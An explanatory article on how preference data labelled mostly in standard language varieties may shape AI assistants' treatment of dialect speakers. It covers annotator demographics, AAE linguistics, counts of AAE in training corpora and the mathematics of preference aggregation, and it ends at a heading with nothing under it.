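# Whose Values AI Models Learn When Preference Data Comes from Standard-Language Annotators

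## How feedback trains a model, and what counts as standard language

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model, a program that predicts text, which its developers have trained further to answer questions and decline dangerous requests. In much of this further training, people called annotators read two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and the developers then adjust the model to make answers like it more likely. Annotators work mostly in a standard variety, the form of a language that schools, governments and publishers treat as correct, such as Standard American English (SAE) or Modern Standard Arabic. Users may write in a regional dialect, a mixture of two languages, or a language that barely appears in the training text. Whether this mismatch changes what a model does depends partly on how the training works and partly on what a dialect is.

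### From base model to assistant

Training starts with a base model, which has learned from a large amount of internet text to predict what comes next, so it continues a prompt rather than answering it. In an example from Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a large base model is given the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplies the right name, then continues with text about Florida's governor, online gambling law and calendar trivia.

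In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model many questions with example answers, some written by people and some by other models, and train it to imitate those answers. The model can now answer questions in the expected format, but it has learned little about which of two acceptable answers people would prefer.

Lambert gives two possible replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. The blunt one tells the user that they'll be fine and should practise a few times, sleep, and stop overthinking it. The warm one says that this sounds stressful and that the reaction is normal, then suggests a single practice run, one or two main points to get across, and some rest. Neither is wrong, so an annotator can't choose between them on accuracy. If the annotator picks the warm one, the question, the winner and the loser together make one item of preference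 data. The item records only that the warm reply beat this particular rival. Annotators often also mark how strongly they prefer an answer, but training commonly keeps only which answer won.

A reward model generalises from these records. It is usually a language model too, trained to take a question and an answer and give a single number, higher for the kind of answer that annotators chose. After enough examples, it will score a warm reply above a blunt one for a user dreading a driving test, even if no annotator saw that question. The method relies on this generalisation, but it can also cause errors, because the reward model can learn any feature that distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones, whether or not the annotators cared about it. Length is a familiar example. If warm replies also tend to be longer, the model may end up rewarding length.

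The last step is preference tuning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the assistant's parameters towards the high scorers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the assistant on the pairs themselves. Either way, the next panicking user is likelier to get the warm reply. (Developers also train on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where a program can do the marking and nobody's taste comes into it.)

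### When the annotator is another model

Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a single human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a comparison by a strong language model costs less than a cent. So developers now get a large share of their preference data from AI feedback, in which a model chooses between answers. In Constitutional AI, the method Anthropic uses for Claude, the model is given a question, two answers and a written principle, and selects the answer that fits the principle better. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for building preference datasets, used a large language model as judge throughout to keep costs down, though it was not meant to replace human judgement altogether.

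Mixing human and AI labelling is also common. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people verify a small set of comparisons by hand, language models label a much larger set, and the reward model's mistakes on the human-checked part determine what gets labelled next. A second stage selects data at scale with no further human supervision. In such a scheme, the judgments and oversights of a few careful annotators have a lot of influence.

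Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. The difference could matter a good deal for dialect, because disagreements among annotators partly cancel out over a large dataset, whereas a judging model with a slight bias against some form of English applies it to every pair it labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any gap between the AI judge's probability of choosing an answer and the human probability. This definition works for many purposes, but it assumes a single human preference to measure against, which may not exist when annotators and users come from different communities.

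### Standards, dialects and the missing "is"

Linguists use "variety" as a neutral word for any form of a language, standard or not. A dialect is a regional or social variety with its own regular grammar and vocabulary, and a vernacular is the variety a community uses every day. The line between a language and a dialect depends more on politics than on grammar. Swedish and Norwegian count as two languages although their speakers generally understand each other, while mutually unintelligible varieties of Chinese are called dialects. The Linguistic Society of America gave these examples in its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997), after a Californian school board met worldwide ridicule for recognising the speech of its Black students.

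That speech was African American English (AAE), which some researchers call AAL or AAVE. Not all African Americans speak it, and those who do may speak it natively or as a second variety, according to APiCS's *Survey chapter* on the variety. The resolution called it "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties". The best-known evidence involves the word "is", which AAE speakers can leave out, saying "he wild" where SAE has "he's wild". This sounds careless to people used to SAE.

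Labov (1969), in *Contraction, Deletion, and Inherent Variability of the English Copula*, worked out where AAE speakers can drop "is", mostly from recordings of groups of boys in Harlem talking among themselves. He found that AAE can drop "is" exactly where SAE can shorten it to "'s". For example, SAE speakers don't shorten the last word of "He's as nice as he says he is", and AAE speakers don't drop it. Labov also found that AAE speakers keep the "'m" in "I'm" in well over 99% of cases.

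The linguist Geoffrey Pullum, in *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes*, adds further conditions on when speakers can omit forms of "be". They keep the past tense, so "I was cool" never becomes "I cool". They also keep the "be" of habit, as in "He be singin'", which means that he usually sings, not that he is singing now. If speakers were forgetting a word, the omissions would not follow these rules. Russian and Arabic omit "is" in the present tense under similar rules, and nobody treats that as an error.

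Labov found that every speaker in the study sometimes dropped "is" and sometimes kept it where AAE allows either. A program that converts text into AAE by deleting every permissible "is" will therefore produce text that is more uniform than people's actual speech.

The gap between standard and everyday language is wider in Arabic. Nobody grows up speaking Modern Standard Arabic. Children learn it at school, and adults encounter it in newspapers, official documents and news bulletins, but people converse in Egyptian, Lebanese, Moroccan and other spoken varieties. "What do you want?", said to a man, is *mādhā turīd* in the standard, *shū baddak* in Beirut and *ʿāyiz ēh* in Cairo. Linguists use the term diglossia for this use of one variety in formal settings and another in daily life. People often text in the spoken form, sometimes in Latin letters with digits for sounds those letters lack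 (*3ayez eh*). So even when annotators and users are all Egyptian, annotators who compare answers in Modern Standard Arabic are working in a variety they learned at school.

Register and code-switching are easy to confuse with dialect. A register is a style suited to a situation. Someone who writes "Will write more soon" on a postcard, to use Pullum's example, would include the "I" in a business letter, but their dialect would be the same. A study that compares formal SAE with casual AAE therefore varies both register and dialect. Code-switching means mixing languages or varieties within a conversation or a sentence, as in the Beirut greeting "Hi, *kīfak*, *ça va*?", which combines English, Arabic and French.

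A language is low-resource if little text is available for training, however many speakers it has. Bengali has more than 200 million speakers, but Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, counted just 71 Bengali examples among the roughly 1.3 million in one open fine-tuning dataset. Bengali was therefore low-resource for a model trained on that dataset, regardless of how much Bengali writing exists elsewhere.

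### Values, form and carry-over

People who worry about standard-language annotators may have any of three concerns, which call for different remedies.

One is that annotators hold different values from other users. If a community found the blunt reply to the panicking speaker respectful and the warm one condescending, annotators from elsewhere would train the wrong manner into the model even if everyone wrote flawless SAE. Ryan and colleagues measured a slant in content that doesn't depend on language. They took 554 questions about countries from an internet forum, such as which one has the best flag, and wrote a fixed answer for each with a gap for the country's name. They had a reward model called Starling score the answers for 181 countries. Since only the name changed, wording can't explain the differences in scores. Across the 21 countries that the pollster Gallup had asked Americans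 about, Starling's ranking correlated with American opinion at 0.93 for 2017 and 0.85 for 2023, where 1 would mean identical order. Starling had learned from GPT-4's judgements, so the result shows that a reward model can carry a national slant, but not that American annotators put it there.

Another worry is that annotators reward the standard form. If the blunt reply said "You gon' be fine" instead of "You'll be fine", its advice and attitude would be the same, but an annotator who shares all of the user's values might still mark it down. Researchers isolate this effect with pairs of texts that have the same meaning in two varieties. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) converted a set of test questions and answers from SAE into AAE by rule and ran both versions through 17 reward models. All 17 gave the SAE versions higher scores on average. On pairs that people had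 written, the results were mixed, with slightly more models favouring AAE than SAE. AAE-speaking linguistics students had rated the naturalness of output from one of the two conversion tools at about 3 out of 5, so some of the penalty may be for stilted writing rather than dialect.

The remaining worry is that even if annotators share the users' values and have nothing against dialect, what the model learns in one dialect may not carry over to another. If every panicking user in the training data wrote in SAE, the model may not give the same warm reply to someone who panics in AAE. Ryan and colleagues found a similar gap using a word-guessing game. One player gives hints, the other guesses, and the language model reads the transcript and names the secret word. There is a right answer, so neither values nor a taste for standard prose affects the score. Before fine-tuning, the models' scores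 on American, Indian and Nigerian English were within about one percentage point of each other. Afterwards they had improved on all three, but by much more on American English, and the gap reached as much as 17.1 points. Skill at following a conversation therefore did not fully carry over. Separate tests are needed to find out whether the same is true of manners and refusals.

A developer with a values problem needs different annotators. If the problem is form, giving the same annotators better instructions might be enough. If the problem is carry-over, the developer needs more questions written in dialect, regardless of who judges the answers.

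### From the annotator to the user

To show that standard-language annotators cause a model to treat other speakers differently, the evidence has to hold at five points:

1. Who annotates: the people or models choosing between the two replies differ in language background from the users who will send the question.
2. Whether they judge differently: given the same pair, the two groups would choose differently.
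3. Whether the reward model learns it: its scores reproduce that difference, and not just some accident of length or layout.
4. Whether training passes it on: the assistant's answers shift along with the scores.
5. Whether users get different treatment: somebody writing in AAE or spoken Arabic receives a worse answer, or a refusal, where a standard writer would not.

With DPO the third and fourth points merge, as no separate reward model exists to inspect.

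Annotators follow written guidelines, and Lambert lists as an open question whether they apply those guidelines or their own values. Labov met a related difficulty in the 1960s. He argued that when speakers of a low-prestige dialect are asked whether a sentence is grammatical, their answers reflect the standard more than the dialect, so he recorded boys talking to their friends. He was studying grammar, not the quality of an assistant's advice, but if the same thing happens in annotation, hiring speakers of African American English (AAE) will change the judgements less than one might expect.

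The fourth point can also fail, as it did in the Starling case. Ryan and colleagues found that the assistant tuned with that reward model ranked countries much more like its base model than like the reward model. Their explanation is that questions about the merits of countries probably never came up during preference tuning, so the reward model's scores for countries could not affect the assistant.

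Unequal treatment of users can also arise without preference data. Most of the dialect gap in the guessing game appeared during supervised fine-tuning, when the models were imitating example answers, and preference tuning changed it comparatively little.

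## Records of who the annotators were and what language they worked in

Developers have published a fair amount about where some of their annotators live and what degrees they hold, less about how they checked those annotators' language, and almost nothing about dialect. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) compared the annotator demographics that five early feedback projects reported. The comparison covers gender, sexual orientation, age, ethnicity, education and country, but not language.

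### OpenAI's and Anthropic's early annotators

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI chose them. Candidates flagged sensitive passages, ranked model answers, wrote their own answers to delicate questions, and named the cultural groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted roughly 75% agreement with its researchers' flags and rankings, and an average mark of six out of seven for the written answers.

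Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The group was mixed in nationality, but OpenAI had chosen its members partly for agreeing with its staff, so a Filipino candidate who kept ranking answers differently from the researchers would probably not have been hired.

OpenAI also published part of its instructions for the final evaluations. It asked for clear language and for an answer to the question the user meant, even if the user phrased it badly, and it told annotators that "football" shouldn't mean American football. The published part doesn't mention dialect. In borderline cases, annotators had to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, and the rating form had a box for answers inappropriate for one. These criteria test register, because most people expect customer-service staff to write politely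 and in the standard variety. An answer such as "You gon' be fine" could therefore lose even without a rule against AAE.

For its early helpfulness and harmlessness data, Anthropic chose US-based workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, based on their writing. The workers wrote their own questions and picked between two answers at each turn. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge answers well. They therefore spot-checked the workers' writing, not their choices, and kept the people whose dialogues were the most sophisticated and varied. They largely let those workers decide what "helpful" meant, and later found that the workers agreed with them only about 63% of the time.

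The spot checks of workers' writing were in effect a language test, though Anthropic didn't call them one. A worker who wrote in AAE depended on the checker to count that as good writing. Anthropic also tried workers from other countries and found the quality considerably lower, again based on spot checks rather than a systematic study.

Between 20 and 28 people, depending on the count, produced about 80% of the data, an average of 3 or 4% each. One worker's sense of what sounds right could therefore noticeably affect the data. Of the 28 people in the demographic report, one was Black.

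OpenAI had surveyed its annotators before, for a project on summarising text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that the annotators were more likely to be White and American, and argues that annotator pools should include members of the groups a model will affect.

### PRISM

In late 2023 Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants, and paid them £9 an hour. They matched their UK and US samples to the census on age, ethnicity and gender, and spread the remaining places across other regions. The participants were born in 75 countries.

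Each participant filled in a survey and then held about six conversations with language models. Participants opened each conversation with a message of their own, up to four models replied, and participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave no guidelines on what makes a good answer. Afterwards, they asked participants whether the winning reply was well written and how much that had mattered, but left them to decide what "well written" meant.

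The survey recorded age, gender, employment, marital status, education, ethnicity, religion, country of birth, country of residence and English proficiency. About 59% of respondents called themselves native English speakers, and another 27% called themselves fluent. The survey had no question about dialect, and Kirk and colleagues state that they have no information on which varieties of English the data represents.

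Their two entry conditions probably narrowed that range. Participants had to be fluent in English, and they had to live in the country where they were born, which was meant to keep expatriates from distorting the national samples. The second condition shuts out a Nigerian in London or a Jamaican in New York, who may well use one variety at home and another at work. (About 12% of participants turned out to have moved anyway.)

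Ethnicity is a poor substitute for the missing question about dialect. PRISM's "Black / African" category of 122 people could include both a Black American from Detroit and a Zulu speaker from Durban. A researcher could look for dialect features in the participants' messages, which the dataset keeps. But the average opening message is about 13 words long, and many messages that short would contain no sentence that differs between AAE and SAE.

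### Community Alignment

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a much larger dataset from Meta. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. A labelling company paid the annotators between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. Meta told annotators to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might value, whereas OpenAI had selected people for agreeing with its researchers.

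Outside India, the organisers confirmed that annotators were native speakers of their country's main language. In India, they assigned each person to Hindi or English, whichever the person knew better. Everyone needed some English. A Brazilian annotator judged Portuguese answers to Portuguese questions, but had to read the instructions and give any requested explanations of their choices in English. Auditors graded those explanations, and a group of 500 trainees could start the real task only once at least 85% of its explanations had earned a medium or high grade. The organisers removed more than 350 people who had failed several checks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the data may not represent places where people speak no English, and that the English requirement may have made less educated people harder to recruit.

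The annotator records include age, gender, ethnicity, education and political orientation, but not dialect. The closest information is the ethnicity data for India, where official figures on ethnicity are scarce and the records use the categories "Indo-Aryan" and "Dravidian", which are names of language families. Hindi is Indo-Aryan, while Tamil and Telugu are Dravidian. About 26% of the Indian annotators, or roughly 310 people, were in the Dravidian group, and all of them judged answers in Hindi or English, so many were probably working in a second language.

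The answers on offer also limit the design. Zhang and colleagues worried that annotators can't express a preference for something they never see. If every answer to a grieving user is secular, nobody can choose a religious one. They therefore had Meta's Llama model write several answers together and instructed it to make them represent diverse values. The instruction doesn't mention language variety. Presumably nearly all the answers were in standard English, Italian or Portuguese, and an annotator who would have preferred one in Neapolitan or AAE had no way to show it.

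Kirk and colleagues compiled most of the figures below; those for Community Alignment come from Zhang and colleagues' tables.

| Data | People with recorded demographics | Main countries | With a degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summaries (2020) | 21 | US 60% | 85% |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT (2022) | 19 | Philippines 22%, Bangladesh 22%, US 17% | 89% |
| Anthropic, helpfulness and harmlessness (2022) | 28 | US 100% | 71% |
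| PRISM (2023) | 1,500 | US 26%, UK 23% | 59% |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 3,603 | India 33%, Brazil 20%, US 19% | about 78% |

The last column matters because people learn the standard variety in school. In all five projects, most annotators had spent years being graded on their writing in it.

### Are they "standard-language annotators"?

The phrase "standard-language annotators" describes the language annotators work in better than the languages they speak. Many live in countries such as India, the Philippines, Kenya and Nigeria, where people commonly speak several languages and switch between them. A contractor in Manila might speak Cebuano with her parents, mix Tagalog and English with her friends, and write formal English for clients. OpenAI would list her as Filipino in its records. She isn't a speaker of standard English in the way a news presenter in Ohio is, but she annotates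 in formal English because her instructions and the text she works on are written in it.

Something similar may be true of annotators who speak AAE. Anthropic's spot checks would favour those who write SAE fluently, and Labov's experience suggests that these annotators might then judge by SAE norms. Even if a developer published a count of the AAE speakers among its annotators, readers could not tell from it whose norms those speakers applied.

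"Standard" is also a vague term, because educated Indian, Nigerian and Philippine English have formal norms that differ from SAE in vocabulary and idiom. An annotator in Lagos could be strict about correct English and still prefer phrases that an American editor would cut. Their choices would push a model away from AAE and, in small ways, away from SAE too.

### The dispute over "delve"

In 2024, people argued publicly about whether annotators' own usage had shaped ChatGPT's style, after readers noticed that it used the word "delve" far more often than most British or American writers. One popular explanation was that the word is ordinary in Nigerian business English and that annotators in Africa had passed it on to the model.

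OpenAI's published records give the idea little support, at least for InstructGPT. By Kirk and colleagues' count, none of the contractors who answered the survey was Nigerian or Kenyan. The respondents were Filipino, Bangladeshi or American, apart from one each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. The explanation could still be right, since about half the contractors didn't answer and OpenAI may have used quite different people for later models.

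InstructGPT's contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning and also ranked the model's answers. The model could therefore have picked up their habits of phrasing by copying those examples, before any training on preference data.

But the word's frequency may have another explanation. "Delve" is slightly formal, and annotators anywhere might take it as a sign of a careful answer. American workers whom Anthropic had chosen for their sophisticated writing could reward it as readily as Nigerians who use it at the office. Neither nationality figures nor the observation that Nigerians use the word more can separate the two explanations. A researcher would need to count the word in the same model's output before and after feedback training, and then have people from several countries choose between answers that differ only in that word.

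### How much African American English the training data contains

Two studies have estimated how much African American English (AAE) is in the text that models learn from, and both used the same automatic classifier. Its makers trained it on tweets with known locations, matching each tweet to the racial make-up of the neighbourhood it came from. The classifier gives each text a probability for each of four categories, one of which corresponds to AAE.

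Mire and colleagues, whose tests of 17 reward models are described in the previous section, found public training data for 13 of them and scored it for African American English (AAE), using up to 30,000 examples from each preference dataset. The average AAE score for those 13 models was between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.39 for a collection of AAE written by people.

These numbers are average scores, not shares of texts, so an average of 0.06 could mean that a few texts are strongly AAE or that nearly all are faintly so. The classifier also seems to respond to more than dialect. The AAE collection, which came mostly from Twitter, still scored 0.19 after people rewrote it in SAE, while test answers that Mire and colleagues converted into AAE by rule scored only 0.10. An SAE text about topics common on Twitter can therefore score higher than a chatbot answer with AAE grammar. The scores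 support the claim that AAE is rare in preference data, but they can't be used to estimate how rare it is.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined 12 open pretraining corpora, the huge text collections from which base models learn. They counted the documents for which a classifier rated African American English (AAE) the most likely category. The share ranged from 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which is limited to educational text, to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which is relatively lightly filtered. In C4, a widely used corpus, it was 0.07%.

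Filtering explains some of this. C4's makers dropped every page containing a term from a block list. This cut the number of documents classed as AAE by around 37%, from about 447,000 to about 281,000, but removed under 8% of all documents. Deas and colleagues also tried 16 filters meant to select good text, and most were more likely to keep SAE than AAE.

They then checked the classifier by hand, which few studies of this kind do. Three native speakers of AAE with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the C4 texts. These readers found AAE features in 45% of the texts where the classifier had put the probability of AAE between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those where it had put the probability at 0.9 or higher. Many of the false positives were lists of search terms and rappers' names. In these bands, the count is too high by a factor of two or more. It may be too low elsewhere, since a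 long page in SAE that quotes a few lines of AAE isn't counted.

The same three readers judged whether the genuine AAE texts were stereotyped and whether a model should produce such text. Deas and colleagues conclude that more than a quarter of C4's AAE texts may be unsuitable. However, the readers agreed on stereotyping no more often than by chance, so that figure depends heavily on who the readers were.

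Chatbots seldom write in AAE unprompted, so preference data contains few AAE answers for annotators to reject. If a reward model gives AAE lower scores, direct rejections of AAE are therefore unlikely to be the main reason. More probably, the model has generalised from something else, such as a preference for polished prose, or it handles AAE badly because it has seen so little of it.

### Feedback from models, and what closed developers don't disclose

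GPT-4 was the annotator for much open preference data. Zhang and colleagues note that UltraFeedback, one of the most popular datasets, takes its preferences from that model. At least six of the 13 reward models whose training data Mire and colleagues could trace used UltraFeedback or a version of it. The number may be higher, because several others were trained on large mixtures whose names don't reveal their contents. A list of datasets also can't show what fraction of all comparisons came from AI feedback, since the datasets differ greatly in size and often overlap.

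Two of the six models also trained on a version of Anthropic's early helpfulness data, so they learned partly from GPT-4 and partly from a few dozen Americans whom Anthropic had picked for their writing. GPT-4 had itself learned from human feedback, so annotators' language can still matter indirectly in AI feedback. A demographic survey of the people who assembled UltraFeedback would not reveal this influence.

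Four of the 17 reward models came with no usable public record of their preference data, although anyone can download the models. Outsiders can't sample the preference data for closed models such as the current versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so they can't run even the flawed classifier on it. They also can't tell how many of the judgements came from people, what language tests those people passed, or whether the written instructions mention dialect. The InstructGPT survey and Anthropic's account of its spot checks date from 2022 and describe models many generations old. They show that two leading developers once selected annotators for agreement with staff or for good writing, but we can only guess whether either still does.

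## What averaging does to a minority's preferences

Even if a developer's records showed that one annotator in ten judged answers differently from the other nine, the reward model would still give each answer a single score regardless of who judged it. Training would therefore have to combine both groups' choices into that score. Simple arithmetic is enough to work out how much of the minority's view remains.

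### One score for everybody

Most preference training relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links scores to choices. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, use it in a form equivalent to this:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here P(A over B) is the probability that an annotator picks answer A over answer B, r(A) and r(B) are the answers' rewards, and exp means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward gap, r(A) − r(B), and it turns any gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged, because it depends only on the gap. The gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A.

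Let A be the warm reply to the panicking speaker and B the blunt one. Nine tenths of the annotators prefer the warm reply with probability 0.7, and the remaining tenth prefer it with probability 0.2. The data doesn't record who belongs to which group, so the reward model sees only the pooled rate:

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65

The reward gap that fits this rate is ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62 in favour of the warm reply. A model trained on the minority alone would have learned a gap of ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39, clearly favouring the blunt reply. Including the minority's choices slightly reduces the gap from the 0.85 that the majority alone would have produced, but the warm reply still ranks higher.

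The minority would need to supply more than 40% of the judgements to reverse the ranking, because at 40% the average preference for the warm reply is exactly 0.5 (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2). If a developer doubled the minority's share of its annotators from 10% to 20%, the reward model would still score the warm reply higher.

### From 65% to 99.8%

Preference tuning then exaggerates the result. The assistant earns reward for high-scoring answers and pays a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues give the ideal solution to this trade-off:

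π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In this formula, π(y) is the probability that the tuned model gives answer y, π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gave it, r(y) is the reward, and β is the weight of the penalty. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A small β weakens the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so differences in reward count for more.

If the starting model gave the two replies equally often and β is 0.1, dividing the reward gap of 0.62 by β gives 6.2, and the odds of the warm reply over the blunt one become exp(6.2), or roughly 490 to 1. The tuned model therefore gives the warm reply about 99.8% of the time, although 35% of the judgements favoured the blunt one. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this preference collapse, because the less popular preference all but disappears, in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*.

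The same calculation for other sizes of minority shows how little moderate changes in recruitment achieve:

| Minority's share of judgements | Pooled preference for the warm reply | Reward gap | How often the tuned model gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 0.62 | 99.8% |
| 20% | 60% | 0.41 | 98.3% |
| 30% | 55% | 0.20 | 88% |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 50% | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |

With β at 1 and equal starting odds, the tuned model would give the warm reply 65% of the time, matching the pool. But real starting models rarely have equal odds. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from a Llama model, it usually assigned nearly all of the pair's combined probability to one answer, possibly because the answers differed in length. A heavy penalty preserves that imbalance, so a form that most annotators prefer can stay rare because the starting model seldom used it. If a starting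 model phrases a reply in AAE only 1% of the time, and 65% of annotators prefer the AAE phrasing, tuning with β at 1 raises its frequency to only 1.8%. With β at 0.1, it reaches 83%.

These figures describe the ideal end point of training. Developers often stop earlier, which weakens the effect. Xiao and colleagues also point out that a real reward model may be overconfident, in which case β partly serves to recalibrate it.

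Collapse isn't always a fault. Rafailov and colleagues observe that if half of people believe a misconception, nobody wants a model to assert it in half of its answers. On matters of taste, matching the pool is also a crude way to serve a minority. With near-total collapse, majority users get the reply they prefer 70% of the time and minority users 20%. If the model instead gave the warm reply to a random 65% of users, the majority's figure would fall to 56% and the minority's would rise to 41%, but the share of all users who get their preferred reply would fall from 65% to about 55%. Giving each group its own favourite would raise that share to 71%, but the model would have to know which group each user belonged to.

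### Borda count, or winning on points

With more than two answers, the pooled ranking can differ even from what the majority wants. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied "hidden context", which is anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. They proved that training under the Bradley-Terry model then ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats its rivals. The proof assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs, and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer.

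Borda count is an old voting rule that, with three options, gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people choosing a colour. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue would beat either of the other colours in a direct vote, but red wins the Borda count with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2, because nobody ranks red last.

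Without green on the list, blue wins. So an option that nobody ranks first determines which of the other two wins, and in preference data the developer decides which answers are on the list. With green included, red, the minority's favourite, wins under Borda because the majority finds it tolerable, so Borda does not simply override the minority. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this tendency to favour compromise may be one reason why models give answers that feel like "the safe average". *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that conflicts with the majority arise even when annotators compare every pair equally often.

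A comparison doesn't record how much the choice matters, which is a more serious problem for minorities. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave them out. Some of the other users then never find out how to pay for college, just to save the majority a few seconds of reading. An Egyptian user who struggles with official Arabic could lose out in the same way if most annotators found a plain explanation in the spoken language slightly tedious.

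Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that hidden context affected reward models trained on Anthropic's early data. Following different instructions, some of Anthropic's workers had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, and the combined data doesn't record which instruction applied. On prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer, a reward model trained on the harmlessness choices preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for one trained on the combined data. The conflict came from the instructions, so annotators with identical values could have produced it.

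### Can one reward model serve divided groups?

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, argue that it can't, and call their theorem an impossibility result. They compare the parameters of the pooled reward model with those of a model fitted to one group alone, and prove that the distance between them is at least

ε(1 − η) / 4D

where η is the group's share of the feedback, ε measures how far its preferences stand apart from everyone else's, and D is a limit on the size of the numbers with which the model represents an answer. The minimum distance grows as the group gets smaller or more distinctive. A second theorem carries the mismatch through to the tuned assistant, where a smaller β makes the guaranteed loss larger, in line with the 99.8% above.

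They then trained reward models on choices GPT-4 made when told to imitate two groups of users with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted the minority's choices 70.4% of the time. This fell to 48.8%, slightly worse than chance, when the majority was twice as large as the minority, and to 42% when it was ten times as large. Accuracy for the majority rose from 66.8% to 71.6%. Real groups are probably less uniform than imitated ones. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from people for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* and found substantial disagreement within each demographic group as well.

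The impossibility theorem rules out only a single reward model that fits every group perfectly, and an imperfect fit may still be good enough. In another experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues simulated users, 80% of whom wanted positive film reviews of any length and 20% of whom wanted short reviews of any tone. Ordinary training, which averages these preferences, produced long, positive reviews, even though short, positive ones would have satisfied both groups. The researchers' alternative method, which trains for whichever group is worst served, got a single model to produce short, positive reviews.

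Xiao and colleagues object that the bias would remain even if the reward model represented human preferences perfectly, because the penalty and the starting model distort the outcome afterwards. In their analysis, repairing only the reward model would not prevent collapse.

Another reply is to settle for a weaker goal. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, agree that RLHF fits a "mythical user" who may resemble nobody, and ask how badly this hurts real users on average. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the trained model delivers, so 1 is ideal. If people pick a perfect answer over a worthless one 99% of the time, and each person judges only one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.3. Nash learning, which finds a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote, achieves the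 best possible guarantee. RLHF's guarantee is at best about twice as bad when people choose very decisively, and can be far worse once training penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point.

But Nash learning doesn't protect minorities. Without the penalty, it amounts to the voting rule that Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend, which always picks an answer that beats every other answer in a direct vote, if there is one. It would choose blue in their example, and it would give everybody the warm reply in the worked example.

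*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) offers the reply most relevant to dialect, which is to let one model give different answers to different groups. Suppose half of users get full value from answer A and none from B, and the other half the reverse. Any fixed mix of the two answers delivers half the possible benefit, while a model that knows each user's group delivers all of it. The researchers tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The method requires knowing users' groups both in training and in use, and the annotator records described earlier don't include dialect.

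But dialect, unlike most group differences, can show up in the question. If AAE speakers write their own questions in AAE, a reward model could in principle learn that the blunt reply suits those questions better. The averaging argument applies in full when AAE speakers judge replies to SAE questions, because nothing in the question indicates whose preferences are being recorded. Even a model that used the question's dialect would still be averaging, over a smaller group, if it answered every AAE message the way the average AAE speaker prefers.

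### Misjudging a dialect without any disagreement

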